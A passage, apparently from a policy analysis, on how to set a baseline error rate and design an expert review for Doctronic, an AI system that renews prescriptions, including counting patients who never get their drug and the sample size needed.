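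The hardest choice is how to count people who have no doctor. They may run out of tablets under existing care, and the baseline should include that as an error of omission. Suppose prescriptions expire for 1,000 people, 100 of them go without a drug they need, and clinicians get 4% of the other 900 renewals wrong. The error rate is 4% for renewals that happen but (100 + 36)/1,000, or 13.6%, for everyone who needed one. If the state used the higher figure, it would have to count Doctronic's failures the same way, including eligible patients who started a request and never got their drug. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, so this could change the result substantially.

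The test would be manageable. If the baseline for completed renewals were 4% and Doctronic's true error rate were 2%, experts would need to review about 485 of its renewals to have an 80% chance of showing that it meets the target. Physicians will review slightly more than that anyway once two medication groups reach 250 prescriptions each. The extra work would be obtaining the full records, having a second expert judge each case, and auditing the clinics.
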